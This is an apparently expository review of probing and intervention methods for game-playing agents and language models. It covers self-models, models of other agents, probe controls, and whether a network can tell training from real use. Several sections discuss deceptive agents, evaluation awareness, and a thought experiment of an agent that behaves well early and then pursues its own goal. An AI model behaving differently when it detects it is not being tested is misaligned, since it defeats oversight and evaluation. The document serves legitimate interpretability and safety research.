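Such an agent can model others without a description of its own policy, because it can run the policy on a different input and use the result. Its ability to model others therefore doesn't show that it understands itself. Similarly, a person can find out how they would react to a scene by imagining it, even if they couldn't have described their own character beforehand. The agent also didn't learn that there are two players with separate goals, since the designers gave each goal its own input.

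A network can model other agents without using a policy of its own. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to observe other agents in small grid worlds and predict their behaviour. It learned to model agents that moved at random, agents that followed fixed algorithms and agents trained by reinforcement learning. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which an observer must predict that someone will look for an object where they left it, even though it has since been moved.

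*Theory of Machine Networks* (2018) explains that ToMnet encodes an agent's lasting character separately from its present mental state. A code for character is close to what a self-model would need, since it describes dispositions that persist across situations, but ToMnet's code describes the agents it observes. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) says ToMnet also understands "its own mental state", but the task the review describes involves only predictions about others. Researchers could look for evidence of self-representation by giving an agent a similar network, letting the network observe the agent's past games among those of other players, and testing whether the agent uses the resulting code to choose its moves.

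### Can a probe find another agent's goal?

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents learn to represent each other without being designed to. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent's input contained its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The agents had no memory and could not communicate.

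A linear probe trained on one agent's activations predicted which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. It was right 50 to 70 per cent of the time on the first hidden layer, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and less accurate on the second hidden layer and on the raw input. Accuracy was generally higher for the agent's own final landmark, as expected, because the activations determine the agent's movements.

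The 33 per cent baseline may be too low. If the three agents always ended at different landmarks, a probe that could read only the agent's own target could rule that one out and guess another agent's correctly half the time. The agents didn't always split up, so the right baseline is probably between 33 and 50 per cent. Matiisen and colleagues also report no comparison with an untrained network. The probe beat chance at the first step, before the agents' movements had revealed anything, so it must have relied partly on their starting positions.

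Another experiment in the same paper shows how agents can coordinate without reading intentions. Under the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark, and one of them went to the same landmark in 99 per cent of successful episodes. The researchers then paired a trained agent with two scripted partners that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving the third free. When the free landmark was the trained agent's favourite, the group covered all three landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes. When the free landmark was one of the other two, the figures were 5 and 2 per cent. The agent had adapted to where its usual partners went, and this habit could be stored entirely in its weights.

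To prevent such habits, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order in which the other agents appeared in each agent's input. The shuffled agents did about equally well with familiar and scripted partners. The probe results above come from these agents, so they describe agents that took their partners into account. The researchers did not alter the decoded goals to see whether the agents would choose different landmarks.

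*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a student's 2026 blog post, reports an intervention in a task where two agents with private goals had to pass through three corridors without colliding. The network had the same kind of recurrent state that Bush and colleagues had probed in Sokoban. A linear probe for the corridor the partner was heading for had an F1 score of 0.344 at the start, about chance, and 0.903 by the fifth step. By then the partner had moved several squares, so the probe may have read the partner's position. When the author pushed the activations towards a different corridor, the agent's next-move probabilities changed slightly, but its route stayed the same. Only one of the three corridor directions in the activations had more effect than a random direction.

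According to the post, the result is also harder to interpret because both agents used the same weights. A representation of where the agent would go from a given square could work equally well for its partner. It would then represent what "an agent like this" does, without marking whose intention it is. The post is informal and nobody appears to have replicated it, but its failed intervention is a reason to be cautious about the successful probe.

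Causal evidence is better for simpler facts about teammates. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained policies that must pass their information through a layer of named concepts, such as a teammate's position or orientation. Interfering with the teammate concepts made agents that coordinated perform worse, and two cooperating agents depended heavily on each other's orientation. Interfering with the concepts that described an agent itself showed how much it left the work to others. The training method supplied these concepts, so the experiments show which ones the agents use, but not which ones they would form on their own.

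It can also be useful for an agent to represent what another agent can see. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) adapted an experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee does best to take food that a dominant one can't see. Their agents learned to pass simple tests of this kind. Passing requires some sensitivity to the other agent's line of sight, but a network could compute that from positions and directions, as it would compute whether a wall blocks a path, without representing the scene from the other's point of view.

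### Measuring the overlap between self and other

If agents do use the same internal code for themselves and for others, it should be possible to measure how similar the two uses are. Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They run a network on two matched inputs, one about the agent itself and one about another agent, and compare the activations. In its simplest form the comparison is

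distance = average of (activation for self − activation for other)²

where a small distance means a large overlap. Adding the distance to the training loss pushes the network to process the two inputs alike. The idea is that deception depends on keeping one's own beliefs and aims apart from those of the victim, so a network with more overlap should deceive less.

"Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap" describes a reinforcement-learning experiment using a game with two landmarks, one of which was the goal. One agent knew which it was, and the other had to infer it from the first agent's movements, so the informed agent could gain by moving towards the wrong landmark. Training the informed agent to represent itself and the other agent more similarly made it behave less deceptively. The average overlap between these representations also distinguished deceptive agents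 from honest ones.

The result is harder to interpret as a finding about self-representation because swapping the two agents in the input also changes which coordinates appear where, and a network's activations will reflect that whether or not it has any concept of self. AlphaZero's input format would have the opposite effect. It is already player-relative, so mirror-image positions for White and Black produce almost identical activations, and the measured overlap would be nearly complete.

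A practical objection is that training for overlap might reduce deception by blurring the distinction between self and other in general. An agent needs to distinguish its own position and goal from those of others to do almost anything in a shared world, and a network that responded identically to every input would have perfect overlap but be unable to do any task. To answer the objection, researchers would have to show that the agent still uses separate information about itself and others in tasks that require it, and that only the deceptive use has gone. An agent trained directly to reduce the distance between its representations of self and other might also learn to do so only for the kinds of input in the training set, and still separate the two elsewhere.

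### Estimates of skill in language models that play games

Language models learn from human text, so they are exposed to a wider range of players than a self-play agent is. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model as it trained on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They fed transcripts of its games to a separate language model and used that model's internal features to label the player's behaviour. The features revealed habits that changed during training, such as asking questions to gather intelligence. A second method, which summarised the transcripts, suggested that the player was proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, but this description did not significantly help automated judges tell early games from late ones. Because both methods analysed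 transcripts, neither shows what the player's own network encodes about its rivals.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) trained a language model to predict the next character in records of human chess games. The records contained moves but no ratings, yet a linear probe on the model's activations could distinguish stronger players from weaker ones. Estimating skill helps the model predict moves because a beginner and an expert will often play differently in the same position. But in pure self-play, both players are about equally strong in every game, so a network has much less to gain from estimating skill.

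Karvonen also changed the model's activations during play. Adding a direction that corresponds to skill raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. The improvement was largest in games that began with a series of random moves. Such openings look like weak play, and the model tends to continue them with weak moves. The model's estimate of skill therefore affects how well it plays, and it can play better than it does by default.

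This estimate of a player's skill is closer to a self-model than anything found in the self-play agents, because it concerns a particular player and influences that player's moves. When the network plays White, its estimate of White's skill describes its own play. However, the network receives only the record of moves, which doesn't indicate which side it is playing. If a human had made the same moves as White, the input and all the activations would be identical.

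## What does a successful probe show?

Karvonen's chess model encodes an estimate of a player's skill, and changing that estimate changes how well the model plays. For most probes of game-playing agents, there is no such second result. A high score on its own shows only that a fact can be predicted from the activations, which has four weaker explanations:

- The fact was already easy to read from the input.
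- The probe learned to work out the answer itself.
- The network encodes something else that usually accompanies the fact.
- The network encodes the fact but does not use it.

### Was the fact already in the input?

The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero. Zhang's probes for the Breakout paddle fail this check, because probes trained on the raw pixels did equally well.

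Doing better than the input doesn't show that training produced the encoding. Suppose a Quake agent receives two numbers, a (1 if its team is red) and b (1 if the room is red). It is in its own base when the two match, and no weighted sum of a and b can express that. But if one randomly weighted unit happens to be active only when both are 1, a linear probe can use

own base = 1 − a − b + 2ab

where ab is the activation of that unit. The probe would then succeed on a network that has learned nothing. McGrath and colleagues point out that even an untrained network gives the probe many more numbers to work with than the input does. The remedy is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Anand's Atari agents failed this test, because the probes scored higher on the untrained network.

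### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe with many adjustable weights can memorise answers. Suppose an agent always plays in the same maze of 100 squares, and a researcher probes it for "a guard can see me". If the activations identify the agent's square, a large probe can memorise the right answer for each square, even if the network encodes nothing about guards. The probe will also pass a test on new episodes, because the same squares come up again.

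In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this. In the maze, the researcher would toss a coin for each square and use the result as that square's label on every visit. The labels are random, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which square. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

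Suppose one probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 on the control, and a second scores 80 and 50. The second probe provides better evidence. Its selectivity is 30 points, and its control score is no better than guessing, so memorising squares can't explain its 80 per cent on the real task. The first probe's selectivity is only 5 points. It can memorise 90 per cent of arbitrary labels, so it could have reached almost 95 per cent on the real task by memorising too. The network may still encode the fact, but the first probe is poor evidence for it.

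Hewitt and Liang tested probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of the language model ELMo. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
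|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points but removed most of the selectivity. In ELMo, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may only mean that probes can identify individual words more easily from that layer.

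The random numbers McGrath and colleagues used as a control for AlphaZero don't test for this kind of memorising. No position appeared twice, so memorising the numbers could not help on the test set. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would assign random labels to something that recurs across positions, such as an arrangement of pawns.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the control task used to measure selectivity, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control. The best model for such a task just memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method had the lowest selectivity of those compared, while other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore more useful as a warning about a particular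 probe than as a measure of how much a network encodes.

### Does the network encode something related instead?

McGrath and colleagues say that a probe can't distinguish a concept from a confounder, meaning something else that varies with the concept. Testing on new positions doesn't help, because the confounder is usually present there too. They also say that no score proves a concept is represented, though they find a sharp rise in the score during training more convincing.

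In chess, it is often impossible to change one concept and leave everything else alone. Suppose a white rook attacks Black's queen, and Black's king is directly behind the queen on the same line. The queen is pinned, because moving it off the line would expose the king. A researcher could make "White can capture the queen" false by moving the queen away, but then the rook would give check. Removing the rook instead would avoid the check but change the material balance. McGrath and colleagues use a pinned queen to show how closely connected chess concepts are.

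When researchers can't change a concept without changing other things, they can compare cases in which a suspected confounder is the same. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state is. The control shuffles the real labels among states from the same point in the chain. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. An equivalent test for a game agent would probe for "I will win" among positions with the same move number and material.

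### Does the network use the information?

To find out whether a network uses a fact, researchers can erase it from the activations and see what the network can no longer do. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

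Before any erasure, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94 per cent. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest answer | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could easily detect where phrases begin, but erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not significantly correlate with the effect of erasure.

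In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent. A network may therefore use information in one situation and not in another. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that the layers before the erasure may have already finished using the information.

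Erasure can also remove too much. To erase one grammatical property, the method removed 738 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 7.1 per cent, but removing 738 random directions also reduced it to 12.3 per cent. Erasure may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check, the team gave BERT the erased property as an extra input and retrained its final stage. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

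### When can an intervention mislead?

Changing activations can create states that the network never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods often do this. The effect can be harmless, but it can also make the network behave in ways that reveal little about its normal operation.

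*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) measures how well such edits work in a chess-playing transformer. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. The network had learned to predict moves from game records, with no reward for winning. The researchers found the piece it was most likely to move, then subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square from the network's activations. If the edit removed the piece from the encoded board, the network should choose a move that is legal without that piece.

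After the edit, the network put 88.8 per cent of its probability on such moves, compared with 41.0 per cent before. Random edits of the same size left its first choice unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time. Edits more than ten times as large produced nonsense. Adding a scaled copy of the network's own state from slightly later in the game also disrupted its play, even though that edit came from a real state.

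The figure of 88.8 per cent is not conclusive, because an edit that merely suppressed the most probable move would also raise the share of legal moves. An example in which White's pawn on e4 could capture a black pawn on d5 is more convincing. The network initially gave this capture a probability of 75.8 per cent. Davis and colleagues then edited the positions of Black's pawns so that the e4 pawn was blocked. Although they did not edit the e4 square, the most probable move became one by a different pawn, at 76 per cent.

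Probes read the board most accurately in layers 7 and 8, but edits to the network's representation of the board worked best from layer 3 to layer 7. Davis and colleagues suggest that very early layers have not yet encoded the board, and that by the later layers the network has already used that information. A researcher who edits only where the probe is most accurate could therefore underestimate how much the network relies on it.

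An edit can also work for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their method takes the activation from one input and copies only its component along a chosen direction into another:

new activation = old activation + (p₁ − p₂) × v

Here v is the direction, and p₁ and p₂ are the amounts of it in the source and the target.

Suppose a capture-the-flag agent has two units. Unit 1 is 1 when the agent holds the flag and 0 when it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. Unit 2 is always 0, though raising it would send the agent home. A researcher searches for a direction that controls the agent's behaviour and finds one that combines both units equally, v = (0.71, 0.71). The activations are (1, 0) with the flag and (0, 0) without it. Copying the component along v from the first case to the second gives (0.5, 0.5). This activates unit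 2, so the agent heads home as if it held the flag. The edit works through a pathway that the agent never normally uses, so it doesn't show that the agent normally represents holding the flag along v.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in a language model, in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did represent the same information, and confirmed its role by tracing how other components used it. So researchers can avoid the illusion, but a successful edit isn't enough to rule it out.

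*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) looked for similar cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units operating outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on one grammar task. An edited state's distance from ordinary states did not reliably show which interventions had worked for the wrong reason.

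### Can an intervention test be too easy to pass?

Some researchers claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that it uses a particular fact. To test this, they match parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the activations thought to represent a variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce with the copied value.

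The matching is usually linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) remove that restriction. They use a non-linear mapping to translate the activations into new variables, change one, and translate them back. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their mappings passed the intervention test 100 per cent of the time on language models with random weights.

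Hewitt and Liang identified this same problem in probes: a powerful enough mapping can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids the problem, but a linear mapping will miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the mapping should be. But they found that simpler mappings were enough as training progressed, so researchers could report how complex a mapping the trained network needs and compare that with what an untrained network needs.

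This objection applies less to the Sokoban and Leela interventions, because they added a probe's direction, copied activations or removed a connection without using a complex mapping. Makelov's concern is more relevant to them, since some of the channels behind the Sokoban probes had no effect on the agent's actions.

### Training an agent to depend on what it reports

Researchers can also try to build the causal link into an agent. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) trained agents to find a named duck in a building with a central room and four outer rooms, with one duck in each outer room. The names usually stayed in the same rooms from one trial to the next but sometimes changed places, so the agent had to remember which duck was where. A decoder turned the agent's recurrent state into a message about which room each duck was in.

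An ordinary decoder has no effect on the agent, so changing its message can't change where the agent goes. Feeding the message back to the agent as an input made little difference, because the recurrent state already contained the same information. In one version of their method, Roy and colleagues therefore reset the recurrent state to its starting value at random moments in training. This left the agent with only the message, so it had to learn to use the message to find the right duck after a reset.

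They then inserted false messages to test whether the agent would go to the room named in the message. Agents trained with the method went there far more often than agents with an ordinary or fed-back decoder, though the effect was weaker when the messages were sentences. However, the team had to reset the agent's memory each time they inserted a message. The result therefore shows that the agent can act on its message when its memory has been reset, but not how much the message affects its behavior when its memory is intact.

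Roy and colleagues call the decoder's output a self-model. In this experiment, the output covers only what the agent has recorded about the ducks, and the decoder learned from correct locations supplied by the training program. They suggest that the method could extend to goals and plans, which would be closer to a description of the agent itself.

### Which checks did the main studies pass?

The table lists what each study's probe outperformed and any evidence that the agent uses the information. Taken together, these two kinds of evidence are strongest for planned moves in Sokoban and chess. Few studies include random-label controls, but their absence matters less for linear probes than for larger decoders such as those used on OpenAI Five.

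| Study | Information | Did better than | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Chess concepts in AlphaZero | Raw input, untrained network and random labels, for many concepts | None |
| Lovering and colleagues | Hex concepts | Scrambled boards | Tests of play, but no edits |
| Anand and colleagues | Game variables in Atari agents | Neither: the untrained network scored higher | None |
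| Zhang | Ball position in world models | Raw pixels | Edits changed predictions, with no random comparison |
| Wijmans and colleagues | House layout in blind agents | Untrained network | Transplanted memory improved another agent's routes |
| Immertreu and colleagues | Position in NetHack rooms | Chance | None |
| Banino and colleagues | Goal location in the grid code | No probe used | Replacing the code sent the agent to a false goal |
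| Jaderberg and colleagues | Facts about a Quake match | Chance and a weaker trained agent | None reported |
| Matiisen and colleagues | Another agent's landmark | Raw input and chance | None |
| Bush and colleagues | Planned route in Sokoban | Raw board | Edits changed the route more often than random ones did |
| Jenner and colleagues | Later move in Leela | Network with random weights | Copying activations and removing a connection weakened the right move |
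| Roy and colleagues | Remembered duck locations | No such comparison | False messages redirected the agent after a memory reset |

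## What can a failed or missing probe rule out?

A probe can fail because the network doesn't encode the fact, or because the researcher looked for it in the wrong form. Either could explain the low scores for paddle position in skilled Pong agents. Later work on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello showed that researchers had looked for the wrong form.

### Probes that missed what the network encoded

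In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the moves so far and learned to predict the next one. Its training included no reward for winning, so it is not an agent that plays to win. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases.

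Li and colleagues used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, and only non-linear ones recovered the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then probed the same network with different labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the other player. The table gives the error rate in the best layer.

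| Study | Labels | Probe | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, untrained network | Black, white, empty | Linear | 26.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 1.7 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 25.0 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.4 |

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on two facts. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let s be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Then

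colour = m × s

where 1 means black and −1 means white. No weighted sum of m and s gives this product. If a network encodes the two facts separately, a linear probe for colour will fail even though the network has all the information.

The error rates fit this explanation. About 53 per cent of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 24 per cent of the time, close to the error rate of the linear colour probes. The other half of the explanation also has support. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar network and found that linear probes could read which colour would move next with over 99 per cent accuracy.

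Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. They pushed the activations along one of these directions to change a disc's owner, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push. The network had therefore learned the player-relative coding that designers supplied in AlphaZero's input. But in both systems "mine" switches sides every turn, so it doesn't tie the network to one side.

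A probe can also fail because of its design. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal in small grids written as text. Their probes received the model's activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. A non-linear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and a linear one 39.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

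That conclusion doesn't follow, because this linear probe could not have drawn the map in any case. Its score for "agent" has the form

w · h + ax + by + c

where h is the list of activations, x and y are the coordinates, and the other letters are fitted weights. The score for "open floor" has the same form, so the difference between the two changes at a constant rate across the grid. It can't favour "agent" on one square and "open floor" on the squares on both sides of it, however the model encodes the agent's position. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting separate weights for each square of the Othello board.

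A probe's accuracy can also depend on when it is applied. The non-linear probe was right about 75 per cent of the time before the model reasoned about its move, but only 60 per cent afterwards. Interventions can also miss information, depending on which layers they change. When Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's choice of action changed only if they did so in all layers at once. If they had tried only one layer at a time, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use the information.

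### What the inputs rule out

A failed probe therefore rules out little by itself, but the network's inputs can sometimes rule out much more. Let T be the label "training game" or "real match", let X be everything that enters the network, and let Z be the activations it computes from X. If the weights are the same in both settings, then

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This is a standard result called the data-processing inequality. A network can lose information about T as it processes its input, but it can't create any.

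The same reasoning puts a limit on a probe's accuracy. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in training games and Q(x) its probability in real matches. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ × the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs

It is 0 if the two settings produce the same inputs equally often, and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The best possible rule guesses whichever setting makes the input more probable. If half the test cases come from each setting, this rule is right with probability

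½ × the sum of max(P(x), Q(x)) = (1 + d) / 2

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the network can see only whether a game had an ordinary or an odd opening.

| Opening | Share of training games | Share of real matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Odd | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so no probe can be right more than 60 per cent of the time. The best rule, guessing "match" after an ordinary opening and "training" after an odd one, is right in 90 per cent of matches and 30 per cent of training games, which averages to 60 per cent.

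This limit applies to linear and non-linear probes in every layer. It also applies to the agent's choice of moves, because the network computes those from X too. If d is 0, an agent can't play one way in training and another way in real matches. In a thought experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, an agent behaves well for two episodes and then pursues its own goal. To do this, it needs some input or memory that distinguishes the early episodes from the later ones, so it could not carry out the plan if its memory reset and it saw the same grid each time.

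A low d is less reassuring if a rare input reveals the setting. Suppose one match in a thousand contains a message that never appears in training, and everything else is the same. Then d is 0.001 and the limit is 50.05 per cent, but an agent that receives the message could still identify the setting with certainty.

Researchers also can't easily measure d in a real game, because there are so many possible inputs. They can train a classifier on the raw inputs, but its accuracy gives only a minimum for d. If the classifier is right 70 per cent of the time, d is at least 0.4, and a better classifier might show that d is higher. The bound is therefore most useful when the designers know that the two settings produce the same inputs, for example because the same program generates both.

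### AlphaZero's training games and real matches

AlphaZero's training games differ from its matches. McGrath and colleagues report that in training, the program adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first thirty plies (a ply is one player's turn), it also picks moves at random, with probabilities that depend on how often the search visited them. After that it plays the most visited move. In the matches that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero faced other programs, had a minute per move and played without this randomness. Sandmann and colleagues report that Leela Chess Zero's training games use similar noise and random choices.

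The network has no input for the noise, the time per move or the opponent's name, but these settings affect which positions arise. An odd opening leaves traces such as misplaced pawns, and the standard input includes the seven preceding positions. So d is above 0, and a probe might distinguish training games from matches fairly well. It could do so by detecting weak opening moves, which are useful for a chess network to encode, even if the network has no concept of training.

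Baldwin's Othello experiments show how much a probe can infer from a network's encoding of the board. He trained a second network on games in which each player usually chose the legal move nearest to a preferred corner, then probed it for the player's preferred corner. The probe was 99 per cent accurate, but a probe on his first network, which had trained only on games without such preferences, was 93 per cent accurate. Discs accumulate near the preferred corner, so a network that encodes the board already contains most of the information the probe needs. A probe for "training game" in AlphaZero would need a similar comparison.

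The bound also holds only if the network has the same weights in both settings. Every 1,000 training steps, AlphaZero replaces the network that generates its training games, so a researcher should run one saved copy on positions from both settings. Otherwise a probe could succeed just by distinguishing one checkpoint from another.

AlphaStar's inputs differ more obviously, because it received summaries of human games only in training. Detecting a summary with a probe would identify a training game, but would not show whether AlphaStar encoded what training is. The same problem could arise with the Quake agent if its designers stopped supplying its previous reward as an input after training.

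For agents with a recurrent state, X is the whole history since the last reset, not just the current observation. Small differences can add up over that history. Suppose a cue appears with probability 0.6 at each step in training and 0.4 in matches, independently of other steps. One step allows 60 per cent accuracy, as before. After 25 steps, guessing "training" if the cue appeared in most of them is right about 85 per cent of the time. A researcher who compared only single frames would therefore set the limit on accuracy too low. If the recurrent state carries over from one game to the next, the relevant history includes the earlier games too.

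### Facts that never vary

Even a d of 0 would show only that an agent can't distinguish one setting from the other. The agent might still represent facts that hold in both settings, such as "I am a trained network". A probe can't test for such a fact within one network because the label never varies, as with AlphaZero's number of training steps. So the lack of a successful probe for a constant fact isn't evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

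The rest of this argument is based on reasoning about how networks work, not on a published result. Training sets the weights, so a researcher could learn something about the training by examining them. KataGo's misjudgement of rings, for example, suggests that rings rarely died in its self-play games. But a network can contain evidence of its training without representing that it was trained.

If a network did store a constant fact about its training, the fact might enter its calculations as a fixed number. Suppose the network chooses

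move = f(x, k)

where x is the position and k stands for "my weights may change after this game". Since k never changes, a second network could compute g(x) = f(x, k) directly and choose the same move in every position, with no part that stands for training. Their moves could not distinguish the two networks. A researcher could alter k in the first network and see what changed, but would still need a reason to interpret it as being about training and not, for example, as a general preference for safe play.

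There are better reasons than failed probes to doubt that AlphaZero stores such a fact. According to Silver and colleagues, its training minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss is the error in the predicted result, where z is the actual result and v the prediction. The second term is lower when the network's move probabilities, p, match those from the search, π. The third penalises large weights, θ. Representing its own training would not help the network predict results or match the search, and any weights it used only for this would add to the penalty. The network's only input is board positions, which contain no description of weights, updates or engineers.

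This makes training awareness in AlphaZero unlikely but doesn't prove its absence, since networks can contain structure that serves no purpose. The argument also doesn't extend to every agent that plays games. GPT-OSS-20B had learned from text before Arghal and colleagues put it in a grid world, and text can explain how engineers train language models. An agent like that could encode facts about training that aren't in the grid world.

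### Has anyone tested a game agent for training awareness?

No published study appears to have probed a game-playing or navigation agent for a representation of its own training, so the lack of positive findings mostly reflects a lack of tests. Carlsmith suggests breaking situational awareness into simpler abilities and testing, for example, whether a model can distinguish inputs from different stages of training. That would be a reasonable first test for a game agent, although the inputs would need careful matching.

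Research on language models provides a positive control, where the fact is probably present and the method should find it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Their main probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random probes and 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length. Linear probes can therefore find this kind of distinction, but they can also miss it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, which gave them a label for each prompt. The best of ten linear probes built on the original model predicted the symbol with a median AUC of only 0.661 across four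 benchmarks. However, the symbol is a trained stand-in for recognition, and the study covers one model. Probe scores can also differ from how well a model uses the information. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that probes kept an AUC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own performance below chance.

### What a proper test would need

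A test in a game agent would need a label that varies within one network, such as whether the training program will use the current game to update the weights. The network would also need an input that carries this information, since otherwise no probe could succeed. But a probe might then detect the input itself rather than what it indicates.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows how large this problem can be. Test prompts for language models often have a fixed format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests don't. A probe trained on data with this difference classified 94.5 per cent of ordinary requests as tests after a language model rewrote them in a test format. When the training data included both kinds of prompt in both formats, the figure fell to 7.2 per cent. However, the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset, so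 the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

For AlphaZero, the equivalent would be four groups of games, with training games and matches each played with and without random openings. Random openings also occur outside training. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study of alternative chess rules, used random choices in the first 20 plies to produce varied games for analysis. If a probe classified these games as training games, it would be responding to the openings.

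Crossing the groups removes the misleading cue, but it may also remove all information about the label. One solution is to give the agent several cues with the same meaning. For example, a lamp could signal an upcoming update in some games, and a tone could signal it in others. Researchers would train the probe on the lamp games and test it on the tone games. If the probe still worked, the network would be encoding something that the two cues share.

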